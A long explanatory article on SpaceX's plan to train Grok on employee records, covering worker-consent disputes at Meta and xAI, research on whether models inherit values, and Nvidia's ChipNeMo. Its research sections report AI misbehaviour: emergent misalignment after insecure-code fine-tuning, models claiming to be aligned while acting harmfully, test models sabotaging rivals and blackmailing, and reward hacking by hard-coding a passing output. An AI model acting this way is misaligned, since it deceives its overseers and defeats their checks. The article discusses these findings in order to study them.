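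Reports conflict on whether tutors could refuse. According to Belanger, some told colleagues on Slack that they had opted out, while more than 200 took part. But employees felt "compelled" to provide the data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*. Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’* says a follow-up notice described making the recordings as a job requirement. Ani is a flirtatious animated companion that xAI released in the summer of 2025. Particle.news notes that xAI denies the claim in the headline. Possibly some tutors refused before the notice went out, or refused afterwards and xAI did not press them.

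The tutors objected to letting their faces be used as training data and to an agreement that would never expire. They trained Grok for a living, so they are unlikely to have objected to training AI in general.

### No real choice

When employees asked to opt out of MCI, Bosworth based his answer on Meta's ownership of the laptop. This is reasonable up to a point, since employers normally decide what software runs on their machines, and engineers can't opt out of having colleagues check their code either. But people can't easily keep private matters off a work computer when they use it to look up their pay, tax forms and medical benefits. And a colleague in Dublin who messaged someone in California had no way to pause the software that could record the message on the recipient's computer.

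The petitioners also complained that Meta had let executives opt out, which they took as a sign that its leaders had little confidence in the safeguards. Meta may instead have done so because executives handle unannounced deals and legal disputes that few others should see. Even so, the exemption shows that MCI could work without recording everybody. Meta chose to make it compulsory for ordinary staff, but later indicated that it didn't need to be.

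Employees who dislike the terms can resign, but 2026 was a bad year to look for another job. Tech companies had laid off more than 150,000 people by the middle of June, according to Bansal. The same pressure makes the Skippy forms weak evidence of consent, because a tutor who was told that the recordings are part of the job may have signed only to keep it.

### Being watched

Meta's promise to keep the recordings out of performance reviews addressed the fear that managers would count keystrokes to find out who was slacking. Many people would still dislike being recorded. If someone types an angry reply to a colleague, deletes it and sends a polite one, a keystroke log includes the angry draft, which the company's email archive does not.

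The promise also depended on Meta controlling who could see the data, which it failed to do. The "performance data" in the leak may well have come from the screens of managers writing reviews. If so, an employee's review could have become visible to the whole company even though Meta never used MCI to judge anyone. Futurism reported that Meta had also recently made employees' use of AI a factor in performance reviews, so staff had an example of the company judging them by what they did on their computers.

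### Reusing work made for another purpose

The petitioners objected to Meta "collecting and repurposing" their data. Employees write for particular readers and reasons, and they may not want the company to use their writing for something they never considered.

An employer can answer that it owns what employees produce at work, even if the law limits how that work can be used. That answer is convincing for some records but not others. An engineer writes a report on a failed valve so that other people can learn from the failure. Training Grok on that report doesn't seem very different from having a recruit study it ten years later. But a message to a friend at work about a divorce or a bad manager was meant for one person. A fair test is whether the author would have written the same thing knowing that an AI model would learn from it.

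A new owner can also put existing material to a new use. When SpaceX bought xAI, it presumably acquired the Skippy videos and the licences, so a rocket company now controls recordings of tutors who had agreed to let an AI startup use their faces.

### Training one's own replacement

Many Meta employees believed MCI would help automate their jobs. Platformer compared it to Taylorism, a practice from a century ago in which managers timed skilled workers with stopwatches, broke their work into simple motions and assigned them to cheaper workers. In Meta's case, the work would go to a cheaper AI agent.

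Meta replied that people would direct and review the agents. Zuckerberg had said that people would be "more important in the future, not less", and the petitioners quoted this to him. But he had also told investors that a single very talented person could now finish projects that used to require big teams. Both statements could be true if Meta needs far fewer employees and each one who remains matters more, but that would not reassure most of the employees it was recording.

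MCI can't have caused Meta's May layoffs, because Meta announced them only two days after it announced the software. To show that companies replace people with AI trained on them, one would need a case where the training led to the dismissals. Laid-off Oracle workers say this happened to them, but Oracle did not respond when Bansal asked for comment. xAI dismissed at least 500 of its tutors in September 2025, telling them that it no longer needed most "generalist" tutors, but in the same email it promised to hire more specialists. It apparently wanted a different kind of tutor, so the dismissals don't show that Grok had learned to do the tutors' work.

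Letting employees opt out would not protect them from replacement. If nine out of ten purchasing clerks agree to be recorded, the agent will probably learn to do their job anyway, and the tenth clerk's job will be no safer than the others'. Employees who mainly fear replacement therefore have good reason to demand an end to the whole programme, as the Meta campaigners did.

### Which complaints apply to SpaceX

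SpaceX has not said whether it will train Grok only on files it already has or will also record people as they work. The answer largely determines which complaints apply.

| Complaint | Training on existing files | Recording computer use as well |
|---|---|---|
| No real choice | Applies unless employees can withhold their files; people who have left may never hear about it | Applies unless SpaceX makes the recording optional |
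| Being watched | Mostly does not apply, although someone may read old messages while sorting them | Applies fully |
| Reuse | Applies strongly to private messages, weakly to engineering reports | Also applies to any older messages and documents that appear on screen |
| Replacement | Applies most to design and analysis | Extends to routine office work |

Using existing files is in one respect worse than what Meta did, even though SpaceX would not have to install anything on anyone's computer. Once Meta had announced MCI, its US employees could at least be careful about what they typed. Some of SpaceX's employees wrote for more than two decades without knowing that a model would learn from their words, and it is too late for them to take the same care.

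SpaceX could avoid most of the reuse complaint by training Grok only on drawings, code and test reports. That would suit Musk's aim of making Grok a better engineer, but it fits less well with his hope that Grok will inherit employees' beliefs. People reveal more of their beliefs in candid messages, which they also have the most reason to keep private.

Musk's praise for his staff may not win them over either. Meta's executives also told employees that they were the best examples for AI to learn from, according to WIRED, but the petition kept growing. Such praise does nothing to calm the fear of replacement and could make it worse. An engineer who believes Musk's promise to investors about Grok's engineering has reason to wonder how many human engineers SpaceX will still employ.

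## Whether a model takes on the values of the people it learns from

Several groups of researchers have tested ideas close to Musk's premise that Grok would inherit its "parents'" beliefs, and their results partly support him. Training on a small amount of text can change how a model behaves, even in situations the text doesn't cover. But the clearest changes came from documents the researchers had produced for that purpose, usually about how an AI should behave. Ordinary human writing, which makes up most of a company archive, had weaker and less predictable effects.

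### Knowing, imitating and acting

Suppose SpaceX's engineers care a lot about reporting bad news quickly. A model trained on their emails could learn this and correctly say how a SpaceX engineer should react to finding a crack. It could also imitate them and write a convincing email reporting the crack. But Musk needs Grok to be disposed to act on the value itself, because only that would make people safer around an AI they could no longer control. If Grok were running a purchasing system and found a forged safety certificate the day before a launch, it would have to report it, even though no engineer had ever written about that situation and nobody had asked it to imitate an engineer.

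A model trained to predict the next piece of text gains knowledge and learns to imitate the people who wrote it. If an email begins "I looked at the weld again last night and", a careful engineer might describe a hairline crack, while a careless one might write that it looked fine. To predict well, the model has to infer from the earlier text what sort of person is writing. Training improves its predictions of both engineers equally, so it can write as either, and nothing in that training makes it favour the careful one.

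*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares such a model to an author who can write many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one persona, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, every training example is evidence about the assistant's character. A reply that slips a security hole into someone's code suggests that whoever wrote it is malicious, so training on many such replies makes the assistant more malicious in general. The researchers work at Anthropic, and their shorter account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, admits two doubts. Later training might also give a model goals of its own, separate from any character, and the theory might fit future models less well as developers make that training longer and more intensive.

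In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models acquire opinions during this later training. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion, and classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example conversations set a model's stances, often very early in the run. The next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, rarely changed them.

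The choice of conversations made a large difference. One small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with an OpenAI model, but more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. Many people with their own opinions contributed to WildChat, but the Llama model's neutrality apparently came from the OpenAI model's replies.

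Later training also tends to move models away from human behaviour in general. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after this training, and the versions without it matched people's behaviour better in almost every direct comparison. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew with each generation.

### Documents that changed a model's conduct

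The best support for Musk comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI systems. To one model's training data they added machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs were tempted to misbehave, for example by deceiving their developers, but behaved well. To another's they added a similar amount about AIs that behaved badly. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one.

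| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, scenarios with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Much of the benefit remained after later training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good documents chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained with the bad documents also did better than the ordinary one. A few dishonest emails in a company archive might therefore do less harm than feared, as long as later training corrects for them.

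These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the documents described AIs. An email about a valve doesn't describe how an AI should behave, so Grok would have to generalize from the engineers' behavior to its own.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, showed how much that connection matters. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written list of values, into about a tenth of the documents their models trained on. Each comment followed a marker that also introduced the assistant's replies in later training. Models trained with the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas they had not trained on, while models without the comments put learning and creativity first. The benefit shrank when later training used ordinary replies, which didn't match the character in the comments.

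SpaceX's emails have no such marker. They are written in the voices of thousands of people, not in Grok's. Training Grok on them unchanged would probably teach it how SpaceX engineers write and think, but later training would still have to make it behave like one of them.

Value training can also wear off. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a model trained on about 3,000 machine-written documents that linked compassion for animals with good results. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. Some of the difference is explained by the documents containing far more text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Grok's later training would be much longer, and most of it would presumably be about coding and office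 tasks.

Little of this research used the writing of a particular group of people. *VASTU* (2026) comes closer to Musk's plan. It tested whether models could predict which comments an online community would favour, and included small models fine-tuned separately on each of 15 communities. It found that language models struggle to recognize a community's values. Grok is far larger and might do better, but the study tested only knowledge, which is the easiest of the three things to acquire.

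### How narrow lessons spread

Training a model on one kind of work can change how it behaves in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and found the same effect after training models on wrong advice about health, law and car repair. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona", in every misaligned model they examined. Suppressing this pattern made the models behave better, as did further training on about 200 harmless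 examples.

This helps Musk's case because it shows that a model can pick up a general character from the way someone does a job. If training on sloppy code can make a model malicious, perhaps training on honest test reports could make it more honest. But nearly all the data that caused the effect was machine-written, and experiments with human writing have had mixed results.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated patterns like the toxic persona, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI model made from the same content did. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data caused broad misbehaviour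 only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand.

But human writing can have broad effects when a model learns to produce it as its own replies. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the answers that users of an online forum had voted worst for chemistry questions. Models fine-tuned on the answers voted best also became misaligned, though less so. The paper notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, which may explain why the best answers also caused misalignment.

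Training Grok on SpaceX's records as ordinary documents might therefore have little effect on Grok's character. Turning the records into replies for Grok to imitate would probably have a larger effect, but that effect might be harmful even if every engineer gave excellent answers.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggests another way Grok might take on the values of SpaceX employees. They told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Similarly, a model trained on an engineer's wiring diagrams might pick up the engineer's honesty.

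*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model is unlikely to take on the values of the people it learns from. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. In one of the paper's tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9 per cent to 50 per cent with LoRA at its most effective setting. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that came before each question, the share dropped to 13 per cent. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, the effect disappeared.

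The trait in these experiments also always came from another language model, so the experiments provide no evidence that people leave hidden traces of their beliefs in technical data. If the effect matters to SpaceX at all, it would be in documents that engineers produced with an AI's help, and the values passed on would be the AI's.

### What a launch report reveals

Test reports are among the records that SpaceX most wants Grok to learn from. This invented report on a cancelled launch has traces of several values:

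> We stopped the count at 41 seconds because a sensor showed low pressure in the oxygen line. The pressure was normal, but the sensor was reading 4 per cent low. A technician had reported the sensor on Monday. I decided to fly with it because replacing it would have delayed us six days, and the programme director agreed. That was a mistake. We are checking every similar sensor before the next attempt.

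| Value | Trace in the report | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | The team is checking every similar sensor | The report form has a box for corrective action |
| Candour | The author admits to a mistake | Everyone already knew who had made the decision |
| Schedule pressure | Six days mattered more than a known fault | The author had good reason to think the risk was small |
| Deference | The author mentions the director's agreement | The author wants to share the blame |

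Training on the report would teach Grok to predict everything in it, including the decision to fly with a faulty sensor. Grok could learn to admit mistakes, but it could equally learn to take the risk and write a graceful apology afterwards. The technician behaved best but appears in only one sentence and isn't quoted. If someone else noticed the sensor but was afraid to mention it, there would be no record of that.

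Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that an explanation can settle this kind of ambiguity. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained such preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

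As in the cheese conversations, several values could explain the behaviour in the launch report. SpaceX could add explanations, such as a note that the team should have listened to the technician, but Grok would then learn the values of whoever wrote the notes at least as much as those of the engineers.

### How much weight company records would have

SpaceX has not published the size of its archive or of Grok's training data, so the figures below are only illustrative. They assume 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 30 billion tokens of company records and a supplemental stage of 300 billion tokens. They also assume that a tenth of the records are candid enough to reveal much about anyone's values.

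| | Share of pretraining text | Share of supplemental training |
|---|---|---|
| All company records | 0.1% | 10% |
| Candid records only | 0.01% | 1% |

In this example, supplemental training makes the records a hundred times more concentrated without adding a single new document.

Even a tiny share of a model's training data can affect how it behaves. Tice and colleagues gave one model its documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last billion tokens, where they made up half the text but less than 0.1 per cent of everything the model had trained on. After later training, it chose badly in 15.2 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model given about ten times as many of these documents, spread throughout its training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) cites research in which specialized text changed the results of later fine-tuning, though it was only 1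 or 2 per cent of the pretraining data. The small size of SpaceX's archive is therefore not a serious objection to Musk's plan.

The timing of supplemental training might matter, since it comes late. Minder and colleagues gave some of their models the value-laden comments only near the end of pretraining. These models became better at resisting users' attempts to trick them into helping with harmful requests, but their priorities in moral dilemmas did not change. The advantage of starting early was also greater in larger models. On one measure of risky choices, it was about 4 percentage points in the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones.

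Both results could be right. Tice and colleagues tested models on the same subject as their training documents, AIs in high-stakes situations, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their comments had never targeted. Late training may be enough to teach a model particular choices but not to change which values it puts first when they conflict, and Musk is hoping for the second. If so, SpaceX would do better to include its records from the start of a new model's training, with something to connect them to Grok's own character.

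### What has shaped Grok so far

xAI shaped Grok's opinions deliberately, through the tutors who rated its answers. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that new tutors had to study a document on the company's principles and on how to spot "woke ideology" in Grok's answers. One principle read "Respect human life: we're on Team Human". According to the document, Grok should answer the question of whether people can be racist against white people with "a hard yes", and it marked down an answer that said yes and then discussed systemic racism.

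Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one described the result as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". These tutors' job was to shape Grok's behaviour, so they influenced it much more directly than SpaceX's engineers would. Yet they were passing on the company's views, which some of them evidently did not share.

Changes to Grok's instructions have altered its behaviour even faster. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update, not the underlying model. The update was live for about 16 hours and added instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. Brazilek and Tidmarsh likewise attribute the change in Grok's persona to content written by users. Pretraining had presumably made Grok able to write like an antisemite,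 and a few lines of instructions were enough to make it do so.

Grok 4 came out the same week. Users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and had looked for what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed the model's instructions. In this case, Grok's knowledge of its owner did affect what it said. SpaceX's archive must contain many messages from people trying to work out what Musk wants, and training on them could strengthen Grok's tendency to look for his views.

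More recent complaints about Grok concern what its makers allowed it to do. New Mexico has sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The state has yet to prove these claims in court. If the allegation about the warnings is true, some employees held the right values and expressed them, but managers overruled them. Training Grok on those warnings would not by itself have changed the managers' decision.

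### Writing the values down

A developer can also write down the values it wants and train a model on them. Anthropic does this with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to teach Claude the constitution. The researchers work with or for Anthropic and were evaluating its models, but they reported failures as well as successes.

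Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude in scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as sabotaging a rival AI. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's replies also included reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate at which a model blackmailed someone from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike the compassion for animals in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment. One likely reason is that the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh's later training had nothing to do with animals.

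Written values have problems too. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that forced models to choose between principles, and found thousands of cases where developers' written guidelines contradicted themselves or were unclear. A model may also learn to recite a document without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked "what Claude thinks" and what they themselves thought.

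Still, anyone can read a constitution and object to a sentence in it, but neither the public nor SpaceX would know in advance what Grok was supposed to inherit from 25 years of company email, because no one can read it all.

### Whose values would count

SpaceX's employees are not representative of people in general, though they may be as admirable as Musk thinks. They chose to work on rockets for Musk, and SpaceX selected them. The company also fired employees who criticized him in a 2022 open letter, so others had reason to keep similar opinions out of their work messages.

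Employees also disagree, and Grok would probably not preserve their disagreements. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) had models answer survey questions as if they were particular people from 12 countries. Both the ordinary training that follows a model's initial training and fine-tuning on the survey answers erased differences between the countries. If something similar happened at SpaceX, Grok would learn from thousands of employees but end up with one set of opinions, perhaps close to those of the employees who wrote the most.

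Someone has to decide which of the employees' beliefs the model keeps. According to IT之家's summary, Musk hopes to give future models values he approves of. If an engineer's beliefs conflicted with xAI's guidelines for tutors, later training would presumably favour the guidelines.

Musk could reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a small group at one company also wrote Anthropic's constitution, and that every developer has to get a model's values from somewhere. An archive of employees' work at least records what thousands of people did when their decisions had real consequences, which is harder to fake than a list of principles. It may also contain good decisions together with the reasons for them, which Kutasov and colleagues found most useful. When engineers delay a launch, they usually have to explain why, often to people who would rather go ahead.

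But the same experiments suggest that the raw records would not be enough. The most efficient data Kutasov and colleagues found was a small set of conversations in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas, much as an engineer might advise a colleague. They had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was about 19 times higher. SpaceX would probably have to rewrite or select its engineers' advice too, and it would need a written standard to do so. The archive would then provide examples for a constitution, which is a sensible use but a more modest one than Musk described.

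### A test of Musk's claim

SpaceX could find out whether Musk is right before it releases Grok 5. The experiment would cost little compared with pretraining a new model:

1. Ask employees anonymously what they would do in several hundred dilemmas. Keep the ones where their answers differ clearly from those of the general public, of engineers elsewhere and of Musk.
2. Make four copies of the same partly trained Grok. Give one no supplemental training, one SpaceX's records, one the same amount of material from another engineering company, and one documents explaining a written set of values. Then put all four through identical later training.
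3. Test whether each copy can predict the employees' answers, whether it can write as one of them, and what it does when nobody mentions SpaceX. For the last test, use realistic tasks, such as the purchasing job with the forged certificate.
4. Put every copy through more reinforcement learning on ordinary work and test them all again.

The testers would have to watch what each copy does instead of asking it about its values. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports on fine-tuning a model on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models produced harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

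Musk's claim would hold if the copy trained on SpaceX's records acted more like SpaceX's employees than the other three copies did, both before and after the extra reinforcement learning. If the copy trained on another company's records changed just as much, the influence would come from engineering work in general rather than from SpaceX's employees in particular. If the SpaceX copy could predict and imitate the employees but acted no more like them than before, Grok would have learned about them without taking on their values.

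## Whether company records make a better model

Musk promised investors that training on SpaceX's files would make Grok better at engineering, which could happen even if the files taught it nothing about right and wrong. This claim is easier to test than his claim about values, because people can check whether a circuit works. In the most detailed precedent, the chip company Nvidia trained models on its internal design files in 2023, and they became much better at Nvidia's own work. There is less evidence that a company's records make a model better at engineering in general, and SpaceX has published nothing that isolates the effect of its own records.

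### Turning work into training examples

The simplest way to use work records is to train a model to predict their text. A developer first has to extract text from slides, spreadsheets and scanned reports, delete duplicates and remove anything the model must not learn. Putting related files together also helps. A change order that reads "increase wall thickness to 3.2 mm" teaches a model very little by itself. If the order follows the test report on a tank that leaked, the model can use the report to predict the new thickness, and so learns something about why tanks leak. Code needs less preparation because it is already text and its history shows what each programmer changed.

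Recordings of computer use become demonstrations for the model to imitate. Suppose the software records an engineer exporting a drawing and sending it to a supplier. In training, the model receives the goal, the current screen and the steps so far, and is adjusted to give a higher probability to the engineer's next action. But the recording doesn't contain the goal, so a person or another model has to write it afterwards. The engineer may also have stopped to read a message or opened the wrong menu. A developer would want to cut the interruption but might keep the mistake, since an agent needs to learn how to recover from errors.

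Past problems with known outcomes can become tasks for reinforcement learning. These tasks take the most work to prepare, but the model can attempt each one many times and find solutions that no employee thought of.

### A fault ticket with a checkable answer

In an invented example, an operator in a launch control room files a software ticket because the displayed tank pressure drops by a third whenever one of three sensors disconnects. An engineer discovers that the program counts a missing reading as zero, so readings of 300, 300 and nothing average 200. The engineer changes the program to ignore missing readings, adds a test that expects an average of 300 and closes the ticket.

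To turn this into a task, a developer restores the code to the version before the repair and gives the model only the operator's complaint, hiding the engineer's diagnosis, repair and test. The developer then runs the hidden test on both versions. The old code should fail with 200 and the repaired code should pass with 300. The task is broken if either result is different.

One test isn't enough, because a model could pass it by writing a program that always displays 300. The developer might add a case with readings of 240, 260 and nothing, where the answer is 250, and rerun all the older tests to check that the repair didn't break anything else. It would be unfair, though, to test what happens when all three sensors disconnect. The engineer may have decided to show a dash, but that isn't in the complaint.

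The model now attempts the task, say eight times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. One common training method compares each score with the average. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. So a ticket is useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always.

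Hardware faults are harder to turn into tasks for a model because nobody can rerun a cracked weld. A developer could give the model the evidence investigators had at the start and compare its answer with the cause they eventually found. But investigators are sometimes wrong, and a model might score well just by blaming whichever part fails most often.

### Why real records are hard to use

Much of what engineers know never gets into a file. An email that says "Agreed, go with option B" is useless without a record of the meeting that came before it. An engineer might have chosen a thickness of 3.2 mm because of a stress calculation, or because the supplier had that sheet in stock. A model trained only on the number could repeat it where it doesn't apply.

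Archives also keep mistakes. If a colleague corrected a calculation aloud, the file still contains the wrong version. SpaceX is also old enough that many of its drawings describe parts it stopped making years ago. Putting the date at the start of every document would help the model distinguish old designs from current ones, but it wouldn't show why the engineers abandoned the old ones.

Tasks with tests avoid some of this, since a wrong answer fails even if it matches the old files. But these tasks cover only work that a program can check, which suits software better than most of what a rocket company does.

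### What Nvidia found

*ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nvidia further trained Meta's openly available LLaMA2 models on its own private code, hardware specifications and other documents. The training used 24 billion tokens of chip-design text and code, according to *ChipAlign* (2024), a later paper on such models. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, this took 20,500 hours of chip time, or about a week on the 128 chips Nvidia used. Meta's original pretraining had taken 84 times as much chip time.

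Nvidia's engineers tested the result on three jobs: answering colleagues' questions, writing scripts for chip-design tools, and summarizing bug reports. For the first, chip designers wrote 88 questions from internal documents, and people rated the answers on a seven-point scale. The engineers also tried letting each model search the documents before it answered. The table shows how many points each combination gained over LLaMA2's ordinary chat model without search.

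| Model | Without document search | With document search |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 chat model | 0 | +2.1 |
| ChipNeMo | +3.3 | +3.9 |

Training on the records helped a great deal, but search alone gave the ordinary model more than 60 per cent of the gain that training alone did. SpaceX could give its own engineers part of the benefit by letting Grok search the files without training on them.

In the test of writing scripts, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored close to zero on a tool that Nvidia had built for itself, because its training data didn't include the tool's commands, but ChipNeMo could use them. GPT-4 did better than ChipNeMo on bug reports, including summarizing the technical details, writing summaries for managers and recommending who should handle the bug. Liu and colleagues thought the extra training helped less with summarizing because it needed less specialist knowledge.

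ChipNeMo and the LLaMA2 chat model had also gone through different later training, so the private records don't necessarily account for the whole gap in these comparisons. The multiple-choice tests are more convincing because Liu and colleagues compared their models with the base models they had started from. The extra training improved the models' knowledge of both Nvidia's designs and circuit design in general, and the larger models gained more. Scores on general academic tests fell slightly.

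The general gain in circuit design is the best support here for Musk's promise. But knowing more about circuits doesn't necessarily mean designing better ones, and the biggest improvements came where the model needed private facts. If Grok follows the same pattern, it will improve most at using SpaceX's own tools and explaining its parts, which would help SpaceX's engineers more than Grok's paying customers.

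Liu and colleagues also found that their models' prediction errors repeatedly jumped at the same points in training, which they blamed on "bad data" and tolerated. When they repeated a small set of company questions and answers too often, the model started giving irrelevant answers from that set. When they trained a finished chat model on the records, it became useless for the jobs they wanted it to do. SpaceX therefore can't safely train a finished Grok on its archive without then repeating much of the later training, including whatever made Grok follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. *ChipAlign* blends the parameters of different models to make chip-design models follow instructions well.

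ChipNeMo is also three years old. Grok has far more engineering knowledge than LLaMA2 had, so public knowledge may already cover some of what ChipNeMo gained from Nvidia's records. But ChipNeMo found that better base models led to better specialist models, so a stronger Grok might make better use of the same files.

### Grok 4.5 and Cursor's data

SpaceX has already trained Grok on a large collection of people's work, though not that of its rocket engineers. Grok 4.5, released in July, learned from trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, the coding company SpaceX was buying. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the data covered existing software and developers' interactions with AI agents, so that the model could learn how programmers work as well as what they produce. SpaceXAI described the material used in supplemental training as anonymized.

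The company told Axios that Grok 4.5 outperformed comparable models on engineering and knowledge work (*Scoop*, 2026). That is encouraging for the general idea, but SpaceX's archive may not have the same effect. Even two trillion tokens of Cursor data would be more than 60 times the 30 billion assumed earlier for SpaceX's records. Cursor's data also came from programmers using the kind of product that Grok 4.5 was meant to improve.

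Cursor had earlier used a similar approach for its Composer 2.5 model. It further trained the open Kimi 2.5 model, and the result came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company can evidently get close to the top by improving someone else's model. But Cursor did not disclose the data it added, so the ranking doesn't show how much its users' work contributed.

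For reinforcement learning on Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified problems and ways to check the solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the practice environments. Some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build by hand. This makes a big archive of fault tickets less essential. A few engineers who know which problems are worth posing may be more useful than 25 years of closed tickets, although real tickets would still contain failures that nobody would think to invent.

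Cursor also accidentally included an old copy of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's coding test. Cursor left the test out of its published results, said it had removed the code for future models and admitted that "the exact impact is unclear". If the developers cannot say how much one codebase changed one score, outsiders are unlikely to work out how SpaceX's archive affected Grok.

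### Which versions contain SpaceX data

Grok 4.6, which SpaceX released on 12 August, the day after it posted the all-hands recording, probably wasn't the model Musk had been talking about, despite the expectations that IT之家 had reported in July. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which describes the model's training and test results, places it in the same "1.5T-scale" family as Grok 4.5. That is too small for the "2T run" in Musk's July post. Grok 4.6's supplemental training also used data generated no later than June, before Musk wrote that post.

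The card mentions "high-quality engineering corpora" without identifying their owner. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a form for the European market that also covers Grok 4.6, lists Cursor's data and data that employees and tutors created where nothing suitable existed. It doesn't list SpaceX's engineering records, but its category of "internally generated data" could include almost anything from inside the company. Some SpaceX files may therefore have gone into Grok 4.6, but neither document confirms it.

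Grok 4.7 is a better candidate. On the August earnings call, Musk said it would follow Grok 4.6 within weeks, as 钛媒体 reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.6下周发布，SpaceX全量数据将用于模型训练*. iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en solo 10 días* (2026) then reported that the model had 2.1 trillion parameters and that its training included SpaceX data. That size fits the 2T run in Musk's July post.

But that report predates the release. When Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributed the improvement to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives the same explanation and doesn't mention SpaceX's files. Grok 4.7 was probably trained on some SpaceX engineering data, but a forecast and a matching size are weaker evidence of this than a statement of what the training data included.

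| Version | Released (2026) | Reported size | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 1.5 trillion parameters | Cursor data, confirmed |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 1.5 trillion | Cursor data, confirmed; engineering data from an unnamed source |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 2.1 trillion | SpaceX data, according to a report before release |
| Grok 4.8 | Not yet released on 10 November | 2.5 trillion | Unclear |

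### The engineering scores

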